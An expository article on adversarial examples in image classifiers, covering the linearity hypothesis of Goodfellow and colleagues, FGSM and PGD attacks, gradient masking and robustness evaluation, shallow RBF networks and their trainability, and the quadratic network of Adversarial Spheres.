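# Highly non-linear neural networks, their trainability, and whether better optimisation could remove adversarial vulnerability

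## Adversarial examples, non-linearity and trainability

An adversarial example is an input, usually an image, that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. A change too faint for a person to notice can turn a correct answer into a wrong one, often given with high confidence. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) attributed adversarial examples to the nearly linear behaviour of neural networks, which engineers build in because it makes networks easier to train. They concluded that there is a trade-off between ease of training and resistance to attack, and suggested that more powerful optimisation methods might eventually escape it by training more non-linear models. This suggestion is hard to test, partly because "non-linear" can refer to two different properties of the same network, and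 partly because many models that seemed robust had only made the particular attack their designers tried less effective.

### Classifiers and attack budgets

A classifier takes an input $x$ (for an image, a long list of pixel values), computes one score per class, $z_1,\dots,z_K$, and predicts the class with the highest score. The scores also depend on the model's parameters $\theta$. A loss $L(\theta,x,y)$ measures how badly the scores fit the correct class $y$. The standard choice is cross-entropy, $-\log p_y$, where $p_y=e^{z_y}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct class. Training adjusts $\theta$ to lower the loss on fixed data, whereas an attacker changes $x$ to raise the loss while $\theta$ stays fixed.

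*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) defines a threat model as a statement of the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. The goal may be any misclassification or one particular wrong class. An attacker with white-box access knows the model and its parameters completely, while black-box access allows at most queries or partial information. The capability, which limits how far the attacker may go, is usually a perturbation budget, epsilon ($\varepsilon$), whose meaning depends on the norm. Under L-infinity no pixel may change by more than $\varepsilon$, while under L2 the Euclidean length of the whole change may not exceed $\varepsilon$. Images in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, have 784 pixels with values from 0 to 1, so a change of 0.25 to every pixel has L-infinity size 0.25 and L2 length $0.25\times\sqrt{784}=7$.

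The choice of norm matters because a perturbation within the budget should never change what the picture shows. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, found a 4 and a 9 in MNIST that were only 2.83 apart in L2, while random noise of up to 0.3 per pixel, which left a 4 still clearly a 4, had an L2 length of 4.8. In L-infinity, the noise is correctly the smaller change, at 0.3, while the closest pair of different digits (excluding 1s) is 0.76 apart. Goodfellow also calls such norm budgets a toy game that is useful for basic research but a poor model of what real attackers do.

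Goodfellow and colleagues changed how GoogLeNet, a deep image classifier, classified a photograph with a budget of only $\varepsilon=0.007$, which corresponds to the smallest bit in an 8-bit image. They also trained logistic regression, a plain linear classifier, to tell 3s from 7s on MNIST. Its clean accuracy (the share of unaltered test inputs that it classifies correctly) was 98.4%. Its robust accuracy (the share it still classifies correctly after the strongest attack tried within the budget) was 1% at an L-infinity budget of 0.25. A measured robust accuracy is normally an upper bound, since a better attack could lower it.

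### One-step and many-step attacks

The attack in both of those examples was the fast gradient sign method, FGSM:

$$x'=x+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big)$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives, for each pixel, the rate at which the loss rises as that pixel brightens. If the loss were linear in the input, the way to raise it most within an L-infinity limit of $\varepsilon$ would be to move every pixel by the full $\varepsilon$, up or down according to the sign of its gradient. This method also gives the exact worst case for logistic regression, because the loss depends on the input only through one weighted sum. For curved functions in general, it extrapolates from the slope at a single point.

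Projected gradient descent, PGD, measures the slope again after every small step:

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\Big(x^t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^t,y)\big)\Big)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$ brings the result back inside the budget, which for L-infinity means clipping each pixel to within $\varepsilon$ of its original value. For L2, the attacker steps along the gradient itself, scaled to a fixed length, and $\Pi$ shortens any change that exceeds the budget. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, started PGD from a random point inside the budget. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the hardest version of their attack took 20 steps of size 2 with $\varepsilon=8$, on a pixel scale of 0 to 255.

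Mądry and colleagues trained two CIFAR-10 networks on FGSM examples. The networks reached 90.9% and 95.1% accuracy under FGSM, but both fell to 0.0% under PGD.

Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) explain how this happens in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*. Training against a one-step attack can reach a low loss either by making the model robust or by curving the loss surface so sharply next to each training input that the gradient there no longer points towards damaging perturbations. They found the second outcome in Inception v3, a large image network. The cosine similarity between one-step and many-step perturbations was about 0.13 in the ordinary network and 0.02 after one-step training. The average gradient grew from 0.10 to 0.17, so the surface had not simply flattened. Adding a small random step before computing the gradient made the one-step attack much stronger again. Training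 had therefore made this network less linear near its data, and the added non-linearity defeated the attack without removing the adversarial examples. Anyone claiming that a non-linear model is robust has to rule out this effect.

### Gradient masking

In gradient masking, a model appears robust because its gradients fail to lead the attack to adversarial examples that do exist. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) used the term for defences that leave a model without useful gradients, and showed that an attacker can get round them by training a substitute model and attacking that instead.

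A one-dimensional example shows how gradient-based attacks can miss an adversarial example. Take an input at $x=0$ with a perturbation budget of 0.2, and a loss that is zero up to $x=0.10$, climbs steeply until $x=0.11$, and then stays high, with the model misclassifying every input beyond that point. The gradient at 0 is exactly zero, so neither FGSM nor PGD started at 0 moves the input, and the model scores as robust despite an adversarial example at 0.15. A random starting point between −0.2 and 0.2 falls beyond 0.10 one time in four, so ten random restarts of PGD would expose the vulnerability with a probability of about 94%. *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (Goodfellow, 2018) creates the same problem with a staircase function that rounds every pixel to one of 255 levels. Rounding barely changes the image, so the model is as vulnerable as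 before, but its derivative is zero almost everywhere.

Gradient masking can occur even when a network computes an ordinary function. The gradient of cross-entropy shrinks towards zero as $p_y$ approaches 1, and a computer eventually rounds it to exactly zero. Multiplying all scores by 1,000 has this effect without changing any of the model's answers. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found a CIFAR-10 network whose gradients had vanished in nearly every coordinate. Dividing its scores by a constant was enough to make PGD effective again.

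The usual checks follow from these examples:

- Take more steps. A many-step attack should not do worse than a single step. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) points to a defence, Sabre, whose published accuracy was higher under 100 steps of PGD than under one step of FGSM, a sign that something was wrong with the evaluation.
- Restart from random points. *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019) reports a CIFAR-10 model that went from 57.4% to only 57.2% when the attack used 100 steps without restarts. With 1,000 restarts it fell to 52.9%, on a subset of 1,000 images.
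- Try an attack that uses no gradients. PGD could not find L2 adversarial examples for the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues even at $\varepsilon=4.5$, where a change can alter the digit itself. An attack that relied only on the network's decisions showed it to be much more fragile.
- Enlarge the budget until the attack always succeeds. An attacker who may move every pixel by more than 0.5 on a scale of 0 to 1 can turn any picture uniformly grey, so a model that still scores well there has not faced a working attack.

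Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, compiled most of these warning signs while examining nine defences from one 2018 conference, and found that seven relied on masked gradients. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, argue that the signs do not cover every case of masking, so passing the checks does not rule it out.

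Croce and Hein's AutoAttack suite turns much of this into a fixed procedure that needs no tuning for the model under test. Two of its four attacks are versions of PGD that set their own step size, starting at $2\varepsilon$ and halving it when progress stalls. One maximises cross-entropy, and the other maximises a ratio of score differences that does not change when the scores are rescaled. The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change that crosses a class boundary, and the fourth, Square Attack, searches at random without gradients. An input counts as broken if any of the four succeeds. AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers for all but one of 49 published models, and for 13 of them the difference exceeded ten percentage points. One CIFAR-10 model had 89.48% robust accuracy under the cross-entropy attack and 0.00% under the score-ratio attack. *Reliable Robustness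 Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) reports that the public leaderboard RobustBench had used AutoAttack to score more than 120 defence models, and *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) still relies on AutoAttack.

Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test. Carlini and colleagues insist on adaptive attacks, designed for the specific defence, because standard attacks were developed on standard networks. Adaptive attacks are especially important for unusual, strongly non-linear models.

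### Non-linear in the input, non-linear in the parameters

A network is a function of both its input and its parameters, and it can be nearly linear in one but far from linear in the other. Adversarial examples concern how the output depends on the input. This dependence is non-linear if the output does not change in proportion to a change in the input, regardless of how the output depends on the parameters.

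Many networks use the rectified linear unit, ReLU, which computes $\max(0,a)$. With its parameters fixed, a ReLU network is piecewise linear in its input. The input space divides into regions, and inside each region every score is a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant. The network's error, however, need not be convex in the parameters. For example, $f(x)=v\max(0,wx)$ perfectly fits a single example with $x=1$ and correct output 1 when $v=1$ and $w=1$, and also when $v=3$ and $w=1/3$. The average of these settings, $v=2$ and $w=2/3$, gives an output of $4/3$. The error therefore rises between two perfect solutions, which cannot happen on a convex, bowl-shaped surface where every downhill path leads to the bottom.

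A kernel machine is the reverse. Its output is a weighted sum of similarities to the training examples, $f(x)=\sum_i\alpha_i k(x,x_i)$, often with $k(x,x_i)=\exp(-\lVert x-x_i\rVert^2/2\sigma^2)$. This is strongly curved in $x$, but training only has to choose the weights $\alpha_i$, which enter linearly. With a squared-error loss the surface is a bowl, and the best weights come from solving a system of linear equations. (The convenience disappears if training also moves the centres $x_i$, as some radial basis function networks do.)

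So non-linearity in the input does not by itself make a model hard to train. Goodfellow and colleagues described the trade-off for deep networks built by stacking units. Their examples are ReLU and similar units, which are nearly linear by design, and older sigmoid units, which practitioners tune to stay mostly in their more linear range.

### Trainability and vanishing gradients

Trainability is a matter of whether a practical algorithm can bring a model's training error down. For deep networks that algorithm is nearly always stochastic gradient descent, SGD, or a close relative. At each step SGD draws a small batch $B$ of examples and moves the parameters against the average gradient:

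$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\frac{\eta}{|B|}\sum_{(x,y)\in B}\nabla_\theta L(\theta,x,y)$$

The step size is $\eta$. A parameter with a gradient near zero hardly moves, however wrong its value is.

Depth can produce such gradients by plain multiplication. Consider a chain of $n$ units with one weight each, $h_l=\varphi(a_l)$ with $a_l=w_l h_{l-1}$ and $h_0=x$. The chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial h_n}{\partial w_1}=x\,\varphi'(a_1)\prod_{l=2}^{n}w_l\,\varphi'(a_l)$$

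The slope of a sigmoid unit never exceeds 1/4. With all weights equal to 1, ten layers therefore shrink the gradient to about a millionth of its size or less, and twenty layers to about a trillionth or less. If each layer's weight times its slope is larger than 1, the gradient explodes instead. A ReLU has a slope of exactly 1 wherever it is active, which is a large part of its appeal.

Almost the same product determines how sensitive the chain is to its input. Since $h_n$ depends on $w_1$ and $x$ only through $w_1x$, $w_1\,\partial h_n/\partial w_1=x\,\partial h_n/\partial x$. A chain that is flat around a training point, as one would like for robustness, therefore passes almost no gradient to its first weight. This illustrates the trade-off between robustness and trainability, but it is hardly a general law, because robustness requires flatness only at the end of training, while SGD needs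 gradients during training. A zero slope at one point also doesn't guarantee robustness, as the staircase showed. A deep network full of saturated units may be hard to train and hard to attack because its gradients are small, and still have many adversarial examples.

### Representation, optimisation and objective

A trained model may fail under a strong attack because no setting of its parameters gives a function that is both accurate and robust, in which case the optimiser is not at fault. Goodfellow and colleagues observe that shallow linear models have this problem, because they cannot stay constant near each training point and also give different outputs at different training points. A network with one sufficiently large hidden layer can approximate any continuous function, so in principle it can represent a function that is both accurate and robust.

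Good weights may also exist without SGD finding them. Training error then stays high, but it also stays high when a model is too small. Mądry and colleagues found that small MNIST networks trained on PGD examples ended up predicting a single class for every input, although ordinary training could make the same networks accurate. They attributed this to limited capacity, but the high training error alone does not rule out a failure of the optimiser.

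The remaining possibility is that training succeeded but the objective was wrong. Ordinary training lowers the loss on unaltered inputs, and nothing in that loss penalises errors on altered ones. After ordinary training, the wide CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had an accuracy of 95.2% on clean images and 3.5% under PGD. When they trained the same architecture, again with SGD, on images that PGD had perturbed to raise the loss, its accuracy was 87.3% on clean images and 45.8% under attack. The architecture could evidently represent a more robust function, and SGD could find one once the loss was computed on perturbed images. Even a perfect optimiser for the ordinary loss would not have produced this robustness by itself.

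If better optimisation could lower the training error of much more non-linear networks, would those networks stay accurate under strong attacks? Where non-linear models have failed so far, was the optimiser the cause, or was it the model or the objective?

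## The 2014 experiment with shallow radial basis function networks

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that a weighted sum is enough to produce adversarial examples when the input has many dimensions, and that deep networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like weighted sums. Researchers had earlier attributed adversarial examples to the extreme non-linearity of deep networks, perhaps made worse by overfitting, which would place the examples in tiny pockets scattered among the ordinary images. Goodfellow and colleagues tested a less linear model by attacking a shallow network of radial basis function (RBF) units, whose outputs depend on the distance between the input and a stored centre. It made fewer mistakes than the near-linear models and assigned low confidence to the ones it made. When they tried to build deeper models on the same principle, training failed.

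### The linearity argument

Consider a unit that multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. If an attacker adds a perturbation $\eta$ to the input $x$, the unit computes

$$w^\top(x+\eta)=w^\top x+w^\top\eta$$

so its output shifts by $w^\top\eta$. Under an L-infinity budget of $\varepsilon$, each product $w_i\eta_i$ is largest when $\eta_i=\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w_i)$, which contributes $\varepsilon|w_i|$. With $n$ inputs and a mean absolute weight of $m$, the whole shift is

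$$\varepsilon\sum_{i=1}^{n}|w_i|=\varepsilon m n$$

If each pixel of an MNIST image ($n=784$) can change by up to 0.25 and the mean weight size is 0.05, the score can shift by up to $0.25\times0.05\times784=9.8$. In logistic regression, that shift would raise a score from −5, a probability of 0.7%, to 4.8, a probability of 99.2%.

Random changes of the same size have much less effect. Suppose a coin toss decides whether each pixel goes up or down by 0.25, and every weight has size 0.05. Most of the contributions cancel, and the shift has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of only $0.25\times0.05\times\sqrt{784}=0.35$. An attacker does better by aligning hundreds of small changes with the weights. For the same reason, random noise is a poor way to train a model against attack. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on images with noise of $\pm\varepsilon$ in every pixel, and it still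 misclassified 86.2% of FGSM examples.

In the formula, the worst-case shift grows in proportion to the number of inputs, $n$, if the weights stay the same size as inputs are added. If the weights instead shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, which keeps the response to random noise constant, the shift grows only with $\sqrt{n}$, so the argument holds in a weaker form. Whether a shift of 9.8 changes the answer also depends on how far apart the class scores were before the shift.

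This explanation is simple arithmetic for a linear unit, but it is a hypothesis for deep networks. Goodfellow and colleagues tested it mainly on maxout networks, whose units output the largest of several weighted sums and are therefore piecewise linear. They took an image of a 4, added the FGSM perturbation at many different strengths, and plotted the ten class scores. The scores followed visibly straight segments, and the wrong answers persisted over wide ranges of strength, which does not fit the idea that adversarial examples lie in tiny pockets. An ensemble of twelve maxout networks still misclassified 91.1% of the examples made against it, which is evidence against the view that adversarial examples are quirks of individual models, since averaging several models should then remove them. They also tested a generative model, which learns the distribution of the images themselves and so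 should resist attack if the trouble were that classifiers never learn what real digits look like. Its error rate was 0.88% on clean images and 97.5% under attack.

These experiments support the claim that the networks were linear enough for a linear attack to work. That is a fairly weak condition, because FGSM only needs the loss to keep rising for the length of the step, which can happen even when the function curves a good deal.

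### The results on MNIST

The RBF network had no hidden layers. For each class it stored a template $\mu$ and computed

$$p(y=1\mid x)=\exp\big((x-\mu)^\top\beta\,(x-\mu)\big)$$

Here the matrix $\beta$ has to be negative definite, so that the probability is 1 at the template and falls towards zero in every direction away from it. A linear unit, by contrast, responds more strongly the further an input lies in the direction of its weights.

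The attack was FGSM with $\varepsilon=0.25$. MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white, so people can still read the digits after a change of this size. In a second test, Goodfellow and colleagues gave the models 10,000 images of Gaussian noise and counted an error whenever a model assigned any class a probability above 0.5.

| Model | Error under FGSM | Mean confidence on those errors | Error on noise | Mean confidence on those errors |
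|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax regression | 99.9% | 79.3% | 59.8% | 70.8% |
| Maxout network | 89.4% | 97.6% | 98.35% | 92.8% |
| Shallow RBF network | 55.4% | 1.2% | 0% | no errors |

The RBF network's mean confidence was 60.6% on clean test images but fell sharply when the attack succeeded, whereas the maxout network's confidence in its wrong answers was very high.

Part of the difference in confidence comes from the output layer. Softmax probabilities for ten classes must add up to 1, so the winning class can never have less than 10%. A mean confidence of 1.2% is possible only because the RBF network scores each class separately and can give all ten a probability near zero. Goodfellow and colleagues also replaced the maxout network's softmax with ten independent sigmoid outputs. Its error rate on noise fell from 98.35% to 68%, but its mean confidence on the errors was 87.9%, so most of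 the difference remained.

The RBF network's perfect score on noise is less impressive because the noise images were extremely far from all its templates. The squared distance between a Gaussian noise image and any template averages at least 784, whereas an FGSM step of 0.25 per pixel moves an image by a squared distance of $784\times0.25^2=49$. Goodfellow and colleagues also trained a maxout network to make no errors on Gaussian noise, and then fooled it by adding a single FGSM step to the noise.

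Goodfellow and colleagues also tested whether different models make the same mistakes. If neural networks all resemble a linear classifier trained on the same data, an adversarial example made for one should push the others towards the same wrong class. They made examples against a deep maxout network, kept those that fooled it, and gave them to the two shallow models. Softmax regression chose the maxout network's wrong class 54.6% of the time and the RBF network 16.0% of the time. When both models being compared were wrong, these figures rose to 84.6% and 54.3%. The RBF network's mistakes were thus less like those of the near-linear models, but 54.3% is far above the roughly 11% expected from choosing at random among nine wrong classes. The RBF network also matched softmax regression's class in 53.6% of cases, from which they concluded that its behaviour had a strong linear component.

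These percentages also let us calculate how often the maxout network's adversarial examples fooled the other models. The RBF network gave the same wrong answer as the maxout network on 16.0% of all the examples and on 54.3% of those it misclassified, so it must have misclassified about 29% of them. The same division gives about 65% for softmax regression. The RBF network was clearly harder to fool than softmax regression with examples made against another model, but examples made specifically against it fooled it 55.4% of the time.

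### How immune the network was

Goodfellow and colleagues called RBF networks "naturally immune to adversarial examples, in the sense that they have low confidence" when fooled. The usual measure of robustness, however, ignores confidence and counts only whether the predicted class is right. By that measure, the network's 55.4% error rate under attack means a robust accuracy of at most 44.6%. They published no clean error rate for this network, so some of the 55.4% may be digits that it misclassified before any attack. The 29% error on transferred examples suggests that it classified most clean digits correctly and that the attack caused a good part of the errors.

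Low confidence is useful if the system may refuse to answer. Since the mean confidence on mistakes was 1.2%, at most 2.4% of the mistakes can have had a confidence of 50% or more. Rejecting everything below 50% would therefore have let through wrong answers on no more than about 1.3% of the test images, which is a good result against this attack. The same rule would probably also have rejected many clean digits, because the mean confidence on those was only 60.6%. In *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples*, a post on common misconceptions, Goodfellow calls refusal better than misclassification but unsatisfying, because a spammer still gains when the filter declines to process messages. He argues that people classify such inputs correctly and that models should too.

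The attack was also poorly suited to finding confident mistakes. If a simple RBF output has the same width in every direction, $p_k=\exp(-b\lVert x-\mu_k\rVert^2)$, and the loss is the usual log loss on each output, then the correct class $y$ contributes $-\log p_y=b\lVert x-\mu_y\rVert^2$, whose gradient $2b(x-\mu_y)$ points directly away from the correct template. Each wrong class $k$ adds a pull towards its own template, weighted by $p_k/(1-p_k)$, which is about 0.01 when $p_k=0.01$. FGSM therefore pushes the image mostly away from the correct template and hardly at all towards any particular wrong one. An image that moves away from its template without approaching another gets a low probability for every class.

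An attacker who wanted a confident mistake would move the image towards the template of a wrong class. Where the image has a pixel value of 0 and the template has 1, raising the pixel by 0.25 reduces the squared difference from 1 to 0.5625. If every difference were like this, a squared distance of 50 would shrink to about 28. With $b=0.05$, the wrong class's probability would rise from 8% to 25%. The reported averages are not enough to determine how much further an attacker could go, because that depends on the widths the network learned.

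Finally, FGSM takes only one step. Stronger methods existed in 2014, and Goodfellow and colleagues cite one of them, the iterative optimiser box-constrained L-BFGS, as a reliable way to find adversarial examples. They report no such test of the RBF network. The 2014 result therefore establishes low confidence under a single weak attack, and leaves open how the network would have performed under a stronger one. In 2026, researchers tested kernel machines, which are closely related to RBF networks, against modern attacks.

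### Why the deeper models failed

A shallow RBF network is in effect a template matcher, and it generalises poorly because its units are not invariant to any significant transformation of the input. If a 1 is drawn as a vertical bar two pixels wide and twenty tall, moving it two pixels to the right blanks 40 pixels and inks 40 others, a squared distance of 80. The FGSM perturbation has a squared length of only 49. A unit narrow enough for the attack to reduce its confidence will therefore also have reduced confidence on the shifted image, although it is still obviously a 1.

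Goodfellow and colleagues described this as a trade-off between precision and recall. Linear units respond to everything in a certain direction, so they detect most instances of a pattern but also many inputs that don't belong to it. RBF units respond only near one point and miss most legitimate variants. Depth might have avoided this trade-off, since later layers could combine many narrow detectors into a broad but selective one. They therefore tried a variety of models with quadratic units, whose response is a second-degree polynomial of the input, including deep RBF networks. The squared term in these units can reduce their response to unfamiliar inputs. Every model with enough of this quadratic inhibition to resist adversarial perturbation had high training error when trained with SGD.

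The derivative of an RBF unit suggests why. Take a unit with centre $c$ and response $\phi=\exp(-br^2)$, where $r^2=\lVert x-c\rVert^2$. Then

$$\frac{\partial\phi}{\partial c}=2b\,(x-c)\,e^{-br^2},\qquad \left\lVert\frac{\partial\phi}{\partial c}\right\rVert=2br\,e^{-br^2}$$

With $b=1$ and $r^2=50$, about the squared length of the FGSM perturbation, $r$ is 7.07 and $e^{-50}$ is about $1.9\times10^{-22}$, so the gradient's length is about $2.7\times10^{-21}$. The same unit's gradient peaks at 0.86, where $r^2=1/2$. A centre that starts 7 units from the data will effectively never move. In the usual 32-bit arithmetic, values between 0.5 and 1 are about $6\times10^{-8}$ apart, so an update this small would be lost to rounding.

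The shallow network can still be trained because the logarithm in the log loss cancels the exponential. When the RBF unit is the output, the loss for the correct class is $-\log\phi=br^2$, and its gradient with respect to the centre has length $2br$, or 14.1 in the example. Training therefore moves even a distant template strongly towards the images of its class. A hidden RBF unit has no logarithm directly after it, so the factor $e^{-br^2}$ stays in the chain rule, and each further RBF layer adds another such factor. Information can also be lost in the forward pass. If every unit in the first hidden layer is far from every image, all its outputs are practically zero, and the next layer receives almost the same input for every image.

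Wider units would be easier to train. With $b=0.01$ and the same distance, the response is 0.61 and the gradient is 0.086, which is large enough for SGD to use. But a unit this wide barely distinguishes a squared distance of 50 from one of 60, where its response is still 0.55. Its inhibition is weak, and its response is almost linear over the distances that matter. This fits the observation that training failed in the models whose inhibition was strong enough to resist attack.

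It is hard to tell whether the optimiser was to blame. High training error alone does not show it, and Goodfellow and colleagues devote a single sentence to the failure, without architectures, error rates or a comparison of optimisers. Their diagnosis has some support, because RBF units can reach zero training error. A kernel machine with a Gaussian unit on every training image fits any labels exactly, provided that no two images are identical. But this construction is shallow and very large, so it does not prove that good weights existed for the deep models of 2014. It also avoids the optimisation problem and does not provide invariance, since a shifted digit is still far from its template. An optimiser that only lowered the training error might have produced a model that fitted the training set and lost confidence under attack, but still did badly on new digits.

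Goodfellow and colleagues nevertheless suggested that stronger optimisers might eventually succeed with more non-linear models. In their closing discussion, they described the goal as optimisation procedures that can train models "whose behavior is more locally stable". Local stability describes what a defender needs better than non-linearity does, because a non-linear function can also change abruptly close to a training image. They also accepted that models have to be trained explicitly to resist adversarial examples. Their method was adversarial training, which soon became Goodfellow's main recommendation.

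### What Goodfellow said later

In his post on misconceptions, Goodfellow still maintained that deep models behave too linearly. He also wrote that he and his colleagues had found adversarial examples for every model they tested, including nearest neighbour, which assigns an input the class of the closest training example. Nearest neighbour is strongly non-linear and classifies inputs by their distance to stored examples, much like a shallow RBF network, so its vulnerability weakens any general claim that such models are immune. The most resistant technique he had studied was deep learning with adversarial training.

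Goodfellow's slides for a 2016 guest lecture at Berkeley, *Adversarial Examples and Adversarial Training* (Goodfellow, 2016), are similarly mixed. One slide is headed "RBFs behave more intuitively", but a list of failed defences includes "various non-linear units". In the slides on universal approximation, Goodfellow argues for changing the training objective because maximum likelihood, the principle behind the ordinary training loss, does not lead networks to learn the resistant function that they could represent.

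Goodfellow made his most explicit case for a stronger optimiser in a guest lecture for Stanford's CS231n course on 30 May 2017. *Lecture 16*, a set of Chinese notes on the lecture, reports that he said some quadratic models resist adversarial examples very well. He also argued that attacking a network is easier than training it, because the output is piecewise linear in the input but non-linear in the parameters. He said the shallow RBF network resisted well but was not accurate enough, while deeper versions were hard to train because their gradient was close to zero nearly everywhere. Batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network to keep them in a usable range, did not solve this. He conjectured that better hyperparameters (settings such as the step size) or a better optimisation algorithm than gradient descent might make it possible to train deep RBF networks, which he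 had not managed to do, and solve the adversarial example problem.

By September of that year, Goodfellow was framing the subject differently. His workshop slides, *Adversarial Machine Learning for Security and Privacy* (Goodfellow, 2017), contrast traditional machine learning, which uses optimisation to find a minimum, with adversarial machine learning, which uses game theory to find an equilibrium. The 2018 overview develops this view at length, and its commentary mentions neither RBF networks nor stronger optimisers. Goodfellow distinguishes cases there by who moves first. If the attacker moves first, the defender can train on the attacks and usually wins. If the defender moves first, the attacker can adapt to the defender's model, which Goodfellow gives as the main reason the problem remains unsolved.

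Goodfellow admits in the overview that he had hoped for something simple, perhaps Bayesian deep networks, that would resist attacks within a norm budget and also do well on inputs that no such budget covers. The best results had instead come from optimising performance under attack directly, and these defences did not generalise beyond the budget used in training. He therefore recommends research on indirect methods, such as changes to the training loss. One example is label smoothing, which trains the model to be slightly less than fully certain of the correct class. The overview also has a point relevant to the 2014 network's low confidence. Goodfellow writes that if two models make equally many errors, the one with lower confidence in its mistakes is better for security.

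## A quadratic network that separates two concentric spheres

Because the deep quadratic models of 2014 failed in training, Goodfellow and colleagues could not find out whether a successfully trained one would resist attack. *Adversarial Spheres* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018), which Goodfellow co-authored, avoided this problem by training a shallow network of quadratic units on an artificial task that it can solve perfectly. The network found a perfect solution when it had an endless supply of fresh data. When trained on a fixed set of a million points, it classified twenty million random test points without a mistake but still had adversarial examples.

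### The task and the network

The task is to classify points by which of two concentric spheres they lie on. Each point is a vector of $d$ numbers, usually $d=500$, with a random direction. Its length is 1 on the inner sphere and $R=1.3$ on the outer one. A rule that compares a point's length with 1.15 never makes a mistake, and no perturbation shorter than 0.15 can change its output. Unlike with photographs, anyone can check the true class of an altered point by measuring its length.

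The network has one hidden layer of $h$ units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the inputs and squares it. The output layer adds up the squares, multiplies the total by a number $w$ and adds a number $b$:

$$\hat y(x)=w\,\lVert Wx\rVert^2+b$$

A positive score means "outer sphere". Doubling the input quadruples the first term, so the model is non-linear in the input everywhere, unlike a ReLU network.

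The decision boundary has a simple shape. The singular value decomposition writes the weight matrix as $W=U\Sigma V^\top$, where $U$ and $V$ only rotate or reflect vectors and $\Sigma$ stretches them along the axes by factors $s_i$. Since $U$ does not change lengths, $\lVert Wx\rVert^2=\sum_i s_i^2z_i^2$, where $z=V^\top x$ is the input seen in rotated coordinates. Setting the score to zero and dividing by $-b$ gives

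$$\sum_{i=1}^{d}\alpha_i z_i^2=1,\qquad \alpha_i=\frac{w\,s_i^2}{-b}$$

With $w$ positive and $b$ negative, this is an ellipsoid centred on the origin, which extends $1/\sqrt{\alpha_i}$ along axis $i$.

On the inner sphere the squares $z_i^2$ add up to 1, so the left-hand side is a weighted average of the coefficients $\alpha_i$. It is largest when the point lies on the axis with the largest coefficient. The network therefore classifies the whole inner sphere correctly only if no $\alpha_i$ exceeds 1. On the outer sphere the squares add up to $R^2$, and the smallest possible value is $R^2$ times the smallest coefficient, which must not fall below 1. Zero error therefore requires

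$$\frac{1}{R^2}\le\alpha_i\le1\quad\text{for every } i$$

With $R=1.3$, the lower limit is $1/1.69\approx0.59$. Geometrically, the ellipsoid must fit between the two spheres. The condition covers every point on both spheres, so we can use it to check whether any points are misclassified without running an attack, and gradient masking cannot affect the result.

A network with at least as many hidden units as inputs can meet this condition. Gilmer and colleagues used 1,000 hidden units for 500 inputs. If 500 of those units each copy one coordinate and the rest have zero weights, then setting $w=1$ and $b=-1.3225$ makes every coefficient about 0.756 and puts the boundary exactly halfway between the spheres. Any errors the network makes therefore cannot be due to a lack of capacity.

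A network with fewer hidden units than inputs always has some coefficients equal to zero, and it ignores the corresponding directions. Such a network can still be extremely accurate. Gilmer and colleagues estimated that one with 1,000 hidden units and 2,000 inputs had error rates of $10^{-21}$ on the inner sphere and $10^{-9}$ on the outer one. *Adversarial Attack Type I* (2018) describes a similar run with 90 hidden units, 100 inputs and spheres of radius 0.8 and 1. Small adversarial changes were hard to find there, but an inner point can be moved along the ignored directions to the outer sphere without changing the network's output. The distance is about 0.4 for a typical inner point.

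### A tiny error rate with most coefficients wrong

Gilmer and colleagues trained the 500-input network with Adam, a variant of SGD that adapts the step size for each parameter. In one run every batch consisted of new random points, 50 million in all, and all 500 coefficients ended inside the permitted range. In another, training reused a fixed set of a million points. The resulting network made no errors on 10 million random points from each sphere, yet 394 of its 500 coefficients lay outside the range. Its estimated error rate was about $10^{-11}$, or one mistake in 100 billion points. (A later version of the paper gives 325 wrong coefficients and an error rate of about $10^{-20}$.)

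No one could measure such a rate by sampling, so they estimated it from the coefficients. A random point on the inner sphere is a vector $u$ of independent standard normal numbers divided by its length. The network misclassifies it when $\sum_i\alpha_iu_i^2>\sum_iu_i^2$, that is, when

$$\sum_{i=1}^{d}(\alpha_i-1)\,u_i^2>0$$

By the central limit theorem, this sum of many independent terms is roughly normal, with mean $m=\sum_i(\alpha_i-1)$ and variance $s^2=2\sum_i(\alpha_i-1)^2$. The error rate is about $1-\Phi(-m/s)$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. This rate depends on the coefficients only through the two sums, so it can be low even when individual coefficients are wrong, as long as they are right on average.

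If half of a network's 500 coefficients are 0.4 and the other half are 1.2, all of them are outside the permitted range. Then $m=-100$ and $s\approx14.1$, so a mistake requires a deviation of 7.07 standard deviations, which has a probability of about $8\times10^{-13}$. The same calculation for the outer sphere gives about $10^{-13}$. Gilmer and colleagues acknowledge that the normal approximation is questionable this far into the tail, but for this example a Chernoff bound, which does not rely on it, puts both error rates below $10^{-15}$.

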